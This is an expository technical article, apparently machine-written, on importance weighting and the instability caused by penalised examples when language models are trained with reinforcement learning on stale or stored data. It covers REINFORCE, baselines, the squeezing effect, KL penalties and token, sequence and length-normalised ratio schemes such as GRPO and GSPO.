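# Importance weighting for training language models on old data with rewarded and penalised examples

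## Background: learning from scored completions, fresh and old

Importance weighting is a statistical correction for learning about one probability distribution from samples of another. In reinforcement learning, a language model attempts tasks, the attempts are scored, and training makes the good ones more likely. Often an earlier version of the model or a different model wrote the attempts, so an importance weight adjusts each attempt's influence according to how likely the model being trained is to produce it now. The weights matter most for attempts that scored badly, because repeatedly penalising old failures can ruin a model. Researchers disagree about how to limit the weights and about whether training needs them at all.

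A *completion* is one full output of a model for a prompt, such as a worked solution to a maths problem. The *current policy*, π, is the model in training, treated as a probability distribution over completions. The *behaviour policy*, μ, is whichever model produced the training completions. *Positive* examples are completions whose probability the training signal pushes up, and *negative* examples are those whose probability it pushes down.

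### The probability and the score of a completion

A language model writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each position it gives every token in its vocabulary a probability, conditional on the prompt and on everything written so far, and one token is drawn. The probability of a completion y with n tokens, given a prompt x, is therefore a product:

$$\pi(y \mid x) = \pi(y_1 \mid x)\; \pi(y_2 \mid x, y_1)\; \cdots\; \pi(y_n \mid x, y_1, \dots, y_{n-1})$$

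Here $y_1$ is the first token, $y_2$ the second, and so on. Three tokens with probabilities 0.5, 0.8 and 0.25 make a completion with probability 0.1. A completion of 500 tokens at 0.9 each has a probability of about 10⁻²³, which is why software works with the logarithm, the sum of the tokens' log-probabilities. Small changes in token probabilities also compound. If training raises each of those 500 tokens from 0.90 to 0.91, the completion becomes about 250 times as likely.

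A reward function then assigns each completion a number, R(x, y). Gholipour, Assuncao and colleagues (2026), in *Rollout Efficiency in Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Large Language Models*, list the common sources of reward: a program that checks the output, a learned reward model where no such program exists, and human preferences. Maths problems suit the first, because a script can find the final answer in the completion and compare it with a stored one. This check takes little compute but is rather crude. Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues (2021), in *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems*, pointed out that some solutions reach the right number by flawed reasoning and still count as correct. Le Roux, Bellemare and colleagues (2025), in *Tapered Off-Policy REINFORCE*, use the simplest scoring, +1 for a correct answer and −1 for an incorrect one, as do the examples below.

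### The REINFORCE gradient

Training aims to raise the expected reward. Leaving out the prompt to keep the notation short, this is

$$J(\pi) = \sum_y \pi(y)\, R(y)$$

The gradient ∇J is the direction in which to change the model's parameters so that J rises fastest. Nobody can compute the sum directly, because it runs over every possible text. The way round this is an identity from calculus, ∇π(y) = π(y) ∇log π(y), which gives

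$$\nabla J = \sum_y R(y)\, \nabla \pi(y) = \sum_y \pi(y)\, R(y)\, \nabla \log \pi(y) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\big[ R(y)\, \nabla \log \pi(y) \big]$$

The last expression is an average over the model's own completions, so we can estimate it by sampling. We draw a completion, score it, and move the parameters a small step along R(y) ∇log π(y). Williams (1992), in *Simple Statistical Gradient-Following Algorithms for Connectionist Reinforcement Learning*, named algorithms of this form REINFORCE and proved that, with a single constant learning rate, the average update equals that rate times the gradient of the expected reward.

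The step raises the log-probability of a completion scored +1. A score of −1 reverses the step and lowers it. The two cases are not fully symmetrical, because probabilities sum to one, so any probability a penalised completion loses must move to other completions. Where it moves depends on the gradient of the softmax function, which turns a model's raw scores (logits) into probabilities. *Group-Relative REINFORCE Is Secretly an Off-Policy Algorithm* (Yao, Chen and colleagues, 2025) uses the standard result that the gradient of a choice's log-probability with respect to the logits is a vector with 1 at that choice and 0 elsewhere, minus the vector of current probabilities.

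Suppose a model assigns probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 to three possible next tokens, A, B and C. If it draws B and the completion earns +1, then, up to the learning rate, B's logit rises by 0.7 while A's falls by 0.6 and C's by 0.1. If it draws C and the completion earns −1, C's logit falls by 0.9 while A's rises by 0.6 and B's by 0.3. A reward therefore raises only the drawn token's logit, while a penalty raises the logits of all the other tokens, and raises the most probable of them most, whether or not it is correct. Because the score applies to the whole completion, a penalty also makes the correct steps in a wrong solution less likely, along with the mistake.

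When a model trains on fresh data, it is penalised less often for a completion as that completion becomes improbable, because it rarely samples it. Training on a stored data set keeps penalising the completion however improbable it has become, and this is how negative examples begin to make training unstable.

### The baseline on fresh data

Estimates from samples are noisy. If every completion for some prompt earns +1, there is nothing to learn, yet each update still pushes up whichever completion happened to come out. The usual remedy is to subtract a number b, the *baseline*, from the reward before the update. In this case b = 1 removes the noise completely. Whatever its value, the baseline leaves the expected gradient alone:

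$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\big[ b\, \nabla \log \pi(y) \big] = b \sum_y \nabla \pi(y) = b\, \nabla \sum_y \pi(y) = b\, \nabla 1 = 0$$

The probabilities sum to 1 whatever the parameters are, so the gradient of their sum is zero. Williams allows b to depend on the prompt but not on the completion that the model drew.

For example, a model might answer a yes-or-no question and be right with probability 0.8. Its only parameter is the gap between the two logits, so ∇log π is 0.2 for the right answer and −0.8 for the wrong one.

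| Baseline | Update after a right answer | Update after a wrong answer | Average update |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 0.40 | 0.00 | 0.32 |
| −0.6 | 0.32 | 0.32 | 0.32 |
| 0 | 0.20 | 0.80 | 0.32 |
| 0.6 | 0.08 | 1.28 | 0.32 |

Changing the baseline leaves the average the same but changes the scatter a great deal. The conventional baseline is the mean reward, which is 0.6 in this example, and it is the noisiest of the four. This is a toy example, but it is consistent with what Williams wrote, which was that there was no theoretical basis for comparing baselines, only a general belief that measuring rewards against an estimate from past experience works better.

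The baseline is now usually the mean reward of several completions for the same prompt. Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a widely used descendant of REINFORCE, uses this baseline and divides each reward's difference from it by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. A group mean breaks Williams's condition because it includes the completion's own reward. Without the division by the standard deviation, this only multiplies the average update by 1 − 1/K, where K is the number of completions in the group. If all completions in a group earn the same reward, every difference is zero and the group contributes nothing to the update, even though the full group had to be generated.

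The cancellation depends on the completions coming from π. When they come from μ, the terms no longer sum to zero, and the baseline changes what the model learns.

### Supervised fine-tuning as the all-positive case

When every example has a reward of +1, the REINFORCE update becomes ∇log π(y). Training then raises the log-probability of the data, which is supervised fine-tuning. The completions may come from people or models. When a model wrote them and a checker removed the wrong ones, the method is positive-only fine-tuning.

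The first row of the table is equivalent to this method, because a baseline of −1 turns rewards of +1 and −1 into weights of 2 and 0, which removes the failures. Arnal, Narozniak and colleagues (2025) make the same observation in *Asymmetric REINFORCE for off-Policy Reinforcement Learning* for rewards of 1 and 0, where a baseline of 0 leaves only the successes and a baseline of 1 leaves only the failures. On fresh samples, then, a step on successes alone has the same expected direction as a step on both kinds of example, so any systematic difference between the two must come from old data.

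### Fresh, stale and stored data

Training is *on-policy* when μ stays equal to π as π changes. For example, a model generates eight solutions to each of 64 problems, is updated once on them, and then generates new ones to replace them.

Training is *off-policy* when the completions come from any distribution other than the current model's. Commonly, a generator runs an outdated copy of the model and receives new parameters every N updates, so some samples are a few updates old when the model trains on them.

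*Offline* training is the extreme form of off-policy training, in which the data file is fixed. In their main experiments, Le Roux and colleagues had a model write 16 candidate solutions to each of 7,473 training questions, scored the roughly 120,000 results, and trained on them in one pass. Training started from the model that wrote them, so the first update was on-policy. Every later update moved π further from the μ that generated the file.

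### Why training uses old data

Generating completions is slow. Hugging Face's *Keep the Tokens Flowing* (2026), a survey of open-source training software, calculates the generation time for one training step with 512 completions. At 2,000 tokens each, a model with 7 billion parameters needs about three minutes on a single H100 processor. At 32,000 tokens each, a model with 32 billion parameters needs about 3.7 hours on one H100, or around 28 minutes on eight. Gholipour and colleagues cite earlier measurements of systems in which training waits for generation to finish, where generation took roughly 70%, 85% and over 90% of the time per step. Their own figures are 49% and 58%, which they attribute to shorter outputs. A strictly on-policy method uses each completion for a single update and then discards it.

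Waiting makes it worse, because completions for one prompt can run from 1,000 to 32,000 tokens and the whole batch is held up until the longest one ends. All sixteen libraries in the Hugging Face survey put generators and trainers on separate processors, connect them through a buffer, and run both at once. The survey included only libraries built for this purpose, so their agreement is less striking than it looks. If the buffer prepares one batch ahead, the data is at most one step old. A deeper queue keeps the processors busier but makes the data older.

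Rewards can also arrive late. Arnal and colleagues mention code generation, web agents, and human feedback as settings where a score takes minutes or hours, leaving an on-policy trainer idle. Yao and colleagues add that some environments are too costly or too unstable to query again, and that practitioners may want to replay past experience or mix in expert demonstrations.

### Staleness and KL divergence

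*Staleness* is the number of training updates made since the behaviour policy was last synchronised with the current policy. *Scaling Laws for Collapse in Asynchronous GRPO* (Song, Xu and colleagues, 2026) studies training with a synchronisation every S updates. Staleness then rises from 0 to S − 1 before returning to 0, and averages (S − 1)/2. Training is on-policy when S = 1, and average staleness is 7.5 updates when S = 16.

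*Where Does Staleness Accumulate?* (2026) separates the lag that builds up while a model is generating a completion from the lag that builds up while the finished completion waits in the pool. Long completions accumulate more lag during generation, so a rule that discards the stalest data may disproportionately discard harder problems. Even with no lag, generation and training software can compute slightly different probabilities from identical parameters.

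Staleness counts updates, which is not the same as distance. As Song and colleagues stress, how far the model has moved also depends on the size and direction of those updates. The standard measure of the gap between two distributions p and q is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, or KL divergence:

$$\mathrm{KL}(p \,\|\, q) = \sum_y p(y) \log \frac{p(y)}{q(y)}$$

KL(p‖q) is zero when p and q are identical and positive otherwise. The order of p and q matters. If p gives two answers a probability of 0.5 each and q gives them 0.9 and 0.1, then KL(p‖q) is about 0.51 and KL(q‖p) is about 0.37. KL(μ‖π) becomes very large when π gives almost no probability to completions that μ often produces, and KL(π‖μ) becomes very large in the reverse case.

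Many training methods maximise the expected reward minus a multiple of a KL divergence, which penalises the model for moving away from a reference policy. Supervised fine-tuning also fits this formula, because raising the log-probability of the data is equivalent to lowering the KL divergence from the data's distribution to π.

### The test problems and the accuracy measures

Much of the evidence comes from two sets of maths problems. GSM8K, which Cobbe and colleagues introduced, has 7,473 school problems for training and 1,319 for testing, all written by people. Each takes two to eight steps of basic arithmetic. In one, a baker makes four batches of two dozen cookies and 16 people share them equally. The answer is 6 cookies each.

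*Measuring Mathematical Problem Solving With the MATH Dataset* (Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues, 2021) introduced MATH, a harder set of 12,500 problems from school competitions, 7,500 of them for training, across seven subjects and five levels of difficulty. Each solution marks its final answer with a box, and the checker treats equivalent forms such as 0.5 and 1/2 as equal. Many studies test on a subset of 500 problems, MATH-500, to save computing time. The language models of 2021 solved between 3.0% and 6.9% of MATH. Later models score far higher, and researchers now use the two sets mainly to compare training methods on small models.

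*Pass@1* is the share of problems that a model solves with a single completion, usually averaged over many draws. *Pass@K* counts a problem as solved if at least one of K completions is right. *Majority voting*, or maj@K, draws K completions and submits the most frequent final answer. Models with the same pass@1 can have very different maj@K. Suppose a model's pass@1 on a problem is 40%. When K is large, the majority vote will almost always be right if the errors are spread evenly over three wrong answers, but almost always wrong if they all fall on one.

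Training can also move the measures in opposite directions. When Cobbe and colleagues fine-tuned a 6-billion-parameter model for 100 passes over GSM8K, its accuracy with one guess rose almost steadily. But the share of problems it solved at least once in 100 guesses peaked within the first few passes and then fell, as the model grew overconfident and its solutions became less varied.

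## Why penalised examples destabilise training on old data

On fresh data with scores of +1 and −1, REINFORCE climbs the expected reward, which can never exceed 1. On a fixed data set the same update climbs a different quantity, because the completions come from μ, which stays put while π changes. As Le Roux and colleagues show, the average step is then the gradient of

$$J_\mu(\pi) = \sum_{y \in T^+} \mu(y) \log \pi(y) \;-\; \sum_{y \in T^-} \mu(y) \log \pi(y)$$

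where T⁺ is the set of right completions and T⁻ the set of wrong ones. The first sum grows as the model imitates the right completions. It has a ceiling, because the logarithm of a probability is never above zero. The second part has no ceiling. It grows without limit as π(y) approaches zero, and a single wrong completion in the data is enough for this to happen.

Suppose one wrong completion makes up 30% of the data. Halving its probability adds 0.3 × ln 2, or about 0.21, to the objective, whether it falls from 0.2 to 0.1 or from one in a billion to one in two billion. The second change has practically no effect on the expected reward, because the model already almost never writes the completion.

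Training on this objective therefore has no point at which to settle. *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* (2025) contrasts this with ordinary gradient descent, which minimises a well-defined loss and has convergence guarantees. Many methods that penalise examples reverse the sign of the learning rate, so those guarantees no longer apply. The damage can take a while to appear. In the GSM8K experiment of Le Roux and colleagues, plain REINFORCE improved the model at first, and only later did the model write mostly solutions with no readable answer.

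### One wrong completion, on old and on fresh data

Take a wrong completion with probability 0.3 under μ, and suppose training has already brought it down to 0.001 under π. To keep the arithmetic simple, treat whole completions as the options of one softmax, each with its own logit. Whenever this completion comes up with a score of −1, its logit falls by 1 − 0.001 = 0.999 times the learning rate. That holds for old and fresh data alike. The difference lies in how often the completion comes up:

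- On old data it is 30% of the samples, so the expected push is 0.3 × 0.999, or about 0.3 times the learning rate.
- On fresh data it is one sample in a thousand, so the expected push is 0.001 × 0.999, or about 0.001 times the learning rate.

Without importance weighting, the stored data lower the probability of the penalised response y 300 times as strongly as fresh samples from the current model would on average. This factor is μ(y)/π(y), the inverse of the importance ratio, where μ is the model that generated the data and π is the current model. It grows with every update because π(y) keeps falling while μ(y) stays at 0.3.

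Counting only the penalties on this one completion, 100 average updates on old data with a learning rate of 1 lower its logit by about 30, which divides its probability by at least 10¹³. On fresh data, each fall in the logit makes the next one smaller, so the same number of updates only lowers the probability from 0.001 to between 0.0008 and 0.0009.

A real model uses the same parameters to produce every completion, so an update that makes one completion less likely also affects the others. Even in an idealised softmax, where each completion has its own logit, penalising one changes the probabilities of the rest.

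### The squeezing effect

As with single tokens, a penalty on one completion raises the logits of the others in proportion to their current probability, whether or not they are correct. A completion's probability can still fall if its logit rises less than the others', because the probabilities must sum to one. The table shows the effect of one penalty at a learning rate of 0.1. The probabilities of the three other completions, A, B and C, start in the ratio 6 : 3 : 1 in both cases.

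| | Penalised completion | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Still common: before | 30.00% | 42.00% | 21.00% | 7.00% |
| Still common: after | 27.90% | 43.68% | 21.39% | 7.03% |
| Already rare: before | 0.10% | 59.94% | 29.97% | 9.99% |
| Already rare: after | 0.09% | 60.78% | 29.49% | 9.64% |

Penalising the common completion lowers its probability by two percentage points and raises that of all the others, much as intended. Penalising the rare completion barely changes its probability, which was already very low, but raises A's by 0.84 points, nearly all of it taken from B and C. If B is the correct answer, penalising a mistake the model no longer makes therefore makes the correct answer less likely.

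For small updates the dividing line is exact. When the penalty falls on y, another completion j gains probability only if

$$\pi(j) > \sum_{k \neq y} \pi(k)^2 - \pi(y)\,\big(1 - \pi(y)\big)$$

The threshold is about 0.015 in the first case and 0.46 in the second, where only A exceeds it. It is high when the model already concentrates its probability on a few options and the penalised option is rare. Language models usually concentrate probability on a few tokens at each position, and old data contain many completions that the current model rarely produces.

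*Learning Dynamics of LLM Finetuning* (Ren and Sutherland, 2024) named this the squeezing effect. The paper proved that, in a softmax classifier, the penalised option always loses probability and the most probable of the other options always gains. The effect on the remaining options depends on the shape of the distribution. They gain as much as the most probable one if the distribution is flat, but lose probability if it is sharply peaked, and lose more when the penalised option was already unlikely.

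Their evidence on language models comes from Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), which trains on pairs of completions for the same prompt and raises the log-probability of the preferred one relative to the rejected one. They used small models of 0.4 to 2.8 billion parameters, and people or other models had written the pairs in advance. During training, they tracked the log-probability of many kinds of text for 500 prompts, including the two completions, paraphrases of both, answers to other questions and scrambled words. Almost all of it became less likely, eventually including the preferred completions.

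The missing probability had gone to whichever token the model already favoured at each position. The log-probability of these tokens, summed over the positions of the preferred completion, rose from −113 to −63 in eight passes over the data. These tokens do not necessarily form a good answer. Ren and Sutherland suggest that this shift in probability is why models trained this way tend to repeat phrases.

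They also tested this explanation experimentally. If penalising unlikely text causes the problem, making the rejected completions more likely beforehand should reduce it. They therefore fine-tuned a model on both the preferred and the rejected completions, then ran DPO as usual. The completions the model already favoured gained less probability, and the others lost it more slowly. Before DPO, this model was slightly worse than one fine-tuned on preferred completions alone. After four passes of DPO, ChatGPT preferred its answers in 69% of comparisons and Claude in 60%. The two judges differ on the size of the benefit, but both results are consistent with the explanation.

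The problem is probably worse for REINFORCE than for DPO, because the DPO update shrinks as the gap between the two completions widens, whereas plain REINFORCE penalises a stored completion at full strength however improbable it has become. However, the proof covers only a single choice and a penalty acting alone. Ren and Sutherland note that a reward in the same context can cancel part of the effect, and that the behaviour of whole sequences is more complicated.

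The same redistribution can be useful when the data are fresh. In *The Surprising Effectiveness of Negative Reinforcement in LLM Reasoning*, Zhu, Xia and colleagues (2025) trained two models on MATH by penalising only the wrong completions that each model had recently produced. One of them, Qwen3-4B, reached a pass@1 of 94.0% on the MATH test set, against 93.9% for GRPO with both rewarded and penalised examples. The model still tends to write fresh mistakes, so penalising them moves a meaningful amount of probability to alternatives that the model already found fairly likely. The result suggests that penalties are not harmful in themselves, although the benefit depends on the model having good alternatives.

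### Correct completions dragged down

Besides losing probability through competition inside the softmax, a correct completion can lose it by resembling an incorrect one. Deng, Ren and colleagues (2025) measured this one question at a time in *On the Effect of Negative Gradient in Group Relative Deep Reinforcement Optimization*. They drew eight completions for each question and kept the questions with both right and wrong answers. For each of these, they made a single GRPO update, recorded how the log-probability of the right completions changed, and reset the model before the next question.

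Training with both rewards and penalties barely made the right completions more likely for many questions, and made them less likely for a good share of the questions given to one 1.5-billion-parameter model. Training with rewards alone often produced gains several times as large.

The questions with the smallest gains had wrong completions that were nearly right. One question was how many odd primes there are below 30. The wrong solution lists the primes correctly and uses a sensible method, but leaves 29 out of its list of odd numbers and so answers 8 instead of 9. GRPO penalises the steps that a wrong completion shares with correct ones as heavily as the mistake. Deng and colleagues explain the small gains with a theory that a penalised token does most harm when the model's internal representation at that point resembles its representation somewhere in a correct completion.

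These data were almost fresh, so staleness cannot be the cause here. Old data add to the problem because training keeps penalising the shared steps even after the model has stopped writing the flawed solution.

Despite this drag, the penalties seem to have done at least as much good as harm. On Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, GRPO averaged 41.1% over five maths tests, compared with 39.8% when Deng and colleagues removed the penalties. Sparing only the most harmful tokens from penalties gave 41.9%. These gaps are small. One of the tests, AIME 2024, has only 30 problems, so one more correct answer there raises the average by 0.67 points.

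Razin and colleagues (2025), in *Unintentional Unalignment*, found a related problem in DPO, where preferred completions can lose probability during training. They devised a score that identifies the pairs most responsible, and removing those pairs reduced the damage. They concluded that the two completions in a pair should be sufficiently distinct.

The fall in the probability of correct completions can also reinforce itself. Deng, Li and colleagues (2025), in *On Group Relative Policy Optimization Collapse in Agent Search*, trained models that answer questions by querying a search engine. In their main example, the probability of correct completions was flat at first, then declined steadily from about step 60 to step 120 while the reward was still rising. The probability then dropped sharply, the gradients exploded and training collapsed. By steps 120 to 140, a single update lowered the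 probability of the correct completions for more than half of the questions examined.

An unlikely token produces a larger gradient than a likely one. The proposed explanation is that as the model loses confidence in everything it writes, wrong completions also become unlikely, so each penalty has a larger effect and lowers confidence further. Penalties also fall on steps that wrong completions share with correct ones. By step 140, about 60% of the wrong completions began with a search that retrieved the same documents as a correct completion did, so the model was often penalised for a good first search. Adding a term that resists falls in probability, applied only to the tokens responsible, prevented the collapse.

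*How Off-Policy Can GRPO Be?* (2026) reports a similar warning sign. When many updates reused completions from one frozen behaviour policy, with only loose limits on the importance ratio, the model kept suppressing the low-scoring completions until they were far less likely than when they were sampled, and training then collapsed. This happened even though the method multiplies each penalty by the token's importance ratio, which shrinks as the token becomes less likely. Token-level weights therefore do not guarantee stability, although they remove much of the excess push in the softmax example.

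### Three reward schemes, offline and online

If penalties on old data cause the instability, removing them should make offline training stable. In *Score Centering Stabilizes Off-Policy Reinforcement Learning*, Marek and Ryabinin (September 2026) trained Qwen3-1.7B, a small language model, on Countdown, a puzzle in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target. One of the three reward schemes they compared gave +1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, so nothing was penalised. Another, the group-centred scheme, used the group mean as the baseline, as GRPO does, which gave wrong answers negative values.

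The researchers created a mismatch by adding a small, fixed random offset to the parameters of the sampler, the copy of the model that generates the completions. They never updated the sampler in the offline runs. In the online runs, they refreshed it from the model in training but kept the offset.

| | Offline, sampler never updated | Online, sampler refreshed but slightly wrong |
|---|---|---|
| +1 / 0 | The only stable scheme | The least stable scheme |
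| Group-centred | Unstable | The most stable scheme |

The results in the offline column are consistent with the objective being unbounded. When rewards are +1 and 0, the second sum in J_μ vanishes, leaving only the sum that is bounded above.

A different mechanism explains the online column. Rewarding completions from a sampler pulls the model towards that sampler. If the sampler is fixed, the model approaches it and stops, but if the sampler is a slightly distorted copy of the model, refreshed after every step, it moves with the model and the same distortion enters again each time. Marek and Ryabinin call this drift and propose score centering, a correction that cancels it. Group-centred rewards are partly positive and partly negative, so they reduce the pull without removing it.

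The experiment used one small model, one puzzle and an artificial mismatch, with three runs for each curve. It gives stronger evidence of which combinations fail than of why they fail. Marek and Ryabinin did not investigate the mechanism behind the offline failure and instead cite Ren and Sutherland. Still, the reversal is a warning against applying the rule that penalised examples are dangerous to every kind of mismatch, since that rule is about data that stay fixed while the model moves away from them.

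### Early stopping and KL penalties

The simplest protection is to stop training before the collapse. This keeps the early improvement and needs no change to the algorithm, but the model misses whatever it could have learned from the remaining data, and someone has to choose when to stop. The training reward is a poor guide for that choice. In the search-agent runs, it kept rising for about 60 steps after the probability of correct completions had begun to fall.

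The other common protection is a KL penalty, whose effect depends on the direction of the divergence. Subtracting β KL(μ‖π) from the objective is the same, up to a constant, as adding β to every reward:

$$J_\mu(\pi) - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\mu \,\|\, \pi) = (1+\beta)\sum_{y \in T^+} \mu(y)\log\pi(y) - (1-\beta)\sum_{y \in T^-}\mu(y)\log\pi(y) + \text{constant}$$

With β = 0.5, the penalties are half as strong but the objective is still unbounded. At β = 1 the wrong completions drop out of the objective, and above 1 the model learns to imitate them. Stability is therefore guaranteed only once the wrong completions no longer count as negatives. Using a lower baseline to stabilise training has the same effect. Le Roux and colleagues object that early stopping, baselines and KL penalties all work by ignoring the negative examples partly or completely.

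The reverse divergence, KL(π‖μ), gives no guarantee either. If π drops a completion that had probability 0.3 under μ and leaves the proportions of the others unchanged, this divergence is only ln(1/0.7), or about 0.36, which cannot offset the unbounded gain from driving the completion's probability to zero. Its upward push on the completion also weakens as that probability approaches zero. In the earlier example, with the completion at 0.001, a KL penalty with β = 1 pushes its logit up by about 0.006 times the learning rate, while the penalised example pushes it down by 0.3 times the learning rate. The divergence does become large if π concentrates on an output that was rare under μ, so it can resist squeezing towards such an output, even though it cannot stop the penalised completion from disappearing.

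In practice, a KL penalty can still help a good deal. *Ring-Zero* (2026), which describes reinforcement learning on a model with a trillion parameters, credits the penalty with limiting how far the policy drifted and preventing an early collapse in entropy, a measure of how varied the model's choices are. But the penalty resists useful changes as well as harmful ones. Le Roux and colleagues list its drawbacks as slower learning, an extra setting to tune, and additional memory and computation. *Stable Asynchrony* (2026) omits the penalty on the grounds that it limits what the model can learn, and the study's experiments support this. However, its test runs on data ten steps old still collapsed, even with a capped importance ratio, so it needed another way to keep training stable.

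## The importance ratio: an exact correction with high variance

Early stopping and KL penalties limit how far a model moves on old data. The importance ratio addresses the cause of the trouble, which is that stored completions come up as often as μ wrote them and not as often as π would. Multiplying and dividing each term of the expected reward by μ(y) turns an average over π into an average over μ:

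$$J(\pi) = \sum_y \pi(y)\,R(y) = \sum_y \mu(y)\,\frac{\pi(y)}{\mu(y)}\,R(y) = \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\mu}\big[\rho(y)\,R(y)\big], \qquad \rho(y) = \frac{\pi(y)}{\mu(y)}$$

Only π depends on the parameters in training, so the identity ∇π(y) = π(y) ∇log π(y) gives

$$\nabla J = \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\mu}\big[\rho(y)\,R(y)\,\nabla\log\pi(y)\big]$$

This is the REINFORCE update with one extra factor, and on average it equals the update on fresh samples. For the wrong completion whose penalty was 300 times too strong on old data, the ratio is 1/300, which removes the excess exactly. The baseline term again averages to zero, because the ratio turns the average over μ back into an average over π.

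The technique is much older than language models. *Eligibility Traces for Off-Policy Policy Evaluation* (Precup, Sutton and Singh, 2000) used it to estimate the value of one policy from the behaviour of another. *Off-Policy Temporal Difference Learning with Function Approximation* (Precup, Sutton and Dasgupta, 2001) proved that, for tasks of bounded length, an algorithm built on such ratios converges to a close approximation of the right values. The paper's lower-variance variants of the algorithm had more bias, and the same trade-off applies to the methods below.

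### What the ratio requires

The behaviour policy μ must give some probability to everything the current policy π can produce. Suppose π now solves a problem 40% of the time by a method that μ never used. The old data cover only the other 60% of what π does, and no weight can make up for the missing examples. A softmax gives every token some probability, but a common sampling setting called top-p removes the least likely tokens altogether. *EPIC* (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2026) sampled from the whole vocabulary to collect training data and used top-p only for testing. A small probability meets the formal condition but may not help much. If μ writes a completion once in a thousand attempts, 16 samples will probably not include it.

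The trainer must also know μ(y), so the generator has to record the probability of each token as it writes. Solutions written by people, or by a model whose probabilities are hidden, have no usable ratio. *Stabilizing Reinforcement Learning with LLMs* (Zheng, Lin and colleagues, 2025) splits each token's ratio into a factor for staleness and a factor for the difference between the probabilities computed by the generation and training software. Recomputing μ(y) in the training software leaves that difference uncorrected.

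### Small differences multiply

The ratio of a completion is the product of its tokens' ratios:

$$\rho(y) = r_1 r_2 \cdots r_n, \qquad r_t = \frac{\pi(y_t \mid x, y_1,\dots,y_{t-1})}{\mu(y_t \mid x, y_1,\dots,y_{t-1})}$$

If each token in a 200-token completion is 2% more likely under π than under μ, the completion's ratio is about 52. If each token in another completion of the same length is 2% less likely, that completion's ratio is about 0.018. The first completion then gets almost 3,000 times as much weight as the second, although no token's probability has changed by more than 2%.

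Ratios average exactly 1 over completions from μ, so the correction is right on average. The trouble is the spread. Zhang, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Importance Sampling in LLM Policy Optimization*, show that if token ratios vary independently, the variance of the full ratio is

$$\mathrm{Var}(\rho) = \prod_{t=1}^{n}\big(1+\chi_t^2\big) - 1$$

where χ²ₜ is the variance of the ratio at position t. Suppose each token's squared ratio averages 1.01, which means that a typical ratio is within about 10% of 1. Over 500 tokens, the squared ratio of the completion averages 1.01⁵⁰⁰, or about 145. Over 1,000 tokens it averages about 21,000.

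If the log-ratios are roughly normal, the median 500-token completion in this example has a weight of only 0.08, and about 1.3% of completions carry half the total weight. Most updates are therefore tiny, with an occasional very large one, and the average over a batch of 512 completions is about as noisy as an average over three or four equally weighted ones.

How quickly this happens depends on how far π has moved. Li and colleagues split each batch into eight updates, so their data were never more than seven updates old. They logged how much the probability of the text up to each token had changed. With completions of around 9,000 tokens, the typical change was a factor of about 2 at the median training step and about 3.5 at the worst. Their method restrains such changes, so the probabilities might change more in an unrestrained run, but the growth is evidently slow while data are nearly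 fresh.

A classical remedy is to divide the weighted sum by the sum of the weights. A very large weight then also increases the denominator, which reduces its effect. This introduces some bias, but Precup and colleagues described the method in 2000 as often faster and more stable in practice. The division adds no information, so if one completion holds nearly all the weight, the average still depends almost entirely on that completion.

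*Anatomy of Off-Policy Policy Gradient* (Cao, Yuan and Xie, 2026) shows that, for a broad class of updates without a KL penalty, no other weight per completion is both less noisy and correct. To keep training from pushing the model away from the best policy once it arrives, the weights at that policy must be proportional to the full ratio for every sampled completion whose reward differs from the baseline. A KL penalty allows another solution, which uses a particular baseline and no ratio. The theorem covers methods that give a whole completion one weight, so it leaves open what happens when each token has its own.

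### Whole completions, tokens and prefixes

The ratio is commonly taken over one of four units. Suppose a completion has four tokens, with ratios of 1.1, 0.2, 1.0 and 1.3. The current policy gives the second token a fifth of the probability that the old policy gave it, and gives the other tokens similar probabilities to before.

| Unit | Token 1 | Token 2 | Token 3 | Token 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
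| Whole completion | 0.29 | 0.29 | 0.29 | 0.29 |
| Single token | 1.10 | 0.20 | 1.00 | 1.30 |
| Length-normalised completion | 0.73 | 0.73 | 0.73 | 0.73 |
| Prefix | 1.10 | 0.22 | 0.22 | 0.29 |

The whole-completion ratio has no bias and the full variance described above. The other three trade some of that accuracy for smaller weights.

**Single token.** GRPO weights each token by its own ratio. This corrects for the change in the probability of that token, but not of the text before it. In the example, tokens 3 and 4 keep roughly full weight, although π now reaches that point only about a fifth as often as μ did. If the completion is wrong, training keeps penalising everything after the second token as if π still reached it as often as μ. However, each weight has much lower variance, about 0.01 in the 500-token example, compared with 144 for the full ratio.

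Zheng and colleagues show when token weights can reasonably replace the exact ratio. When every token ratio is very close to 1, the product is approximately 1 plus the sum of the small differences, and the token-weighted gradient matches the exact one to the same accuracy. If each of 200 tokens becomes 0.02% more likely, the approximation gives 1.040 and the exact ratio is 1.041. If each becomes 2% more likely, the approximation gives 5, but the exact ratio is 52. If each becomes 2% less likely, the approximation gives −3, which is impossible because ratios can't be negative. Their experiments on a 30-billion-parameter model fit this account. Token weights alone gave the most stable training when each batch was used for one update. With several updates per batch, stable training also required clipping, which ignores tokens whose ratio has moved too far from 1.

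**Length-normalised completion.** Qwen, Alibaba's language-model team, introduced Group Sequence Policy Optimization (GSPO) in 2025. It takes the nth root of the full ratio, which is the geometric mean of the token ratios:

$$s(y) = \rho(y)^{1/n}$$

Every token in the completion shares this weight. The root keeps weights in a similar range for completions of all lengths. If each of 200 tokens has become 2% more likely, the weight is 1.02, while the exact weight is 52. The root also averages out errors in individual token probabilities. Qwen reports that GSPO trained a mixture-of-experts model, which uses only some of its parameters for each token, without the extra techniques that GRPO needed to converge.

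But the root removes nearly all of the correction. Weighting samples from μ by s(y) is like sampling in proportion to μ(y)^(1 − 1/n) π(y)^(1/n). At 500 tokens, the exponent on π is 0.002. *ReSPO* (2026) points out that the strength of the correction therefore depends on length. If completions of 100 and 1,000 tokens each have an average log-ratio of 0.02 per token, both get a weight of 1.02, but the exact ratio is about 7 for the shorter one and 500 million for the longer one.

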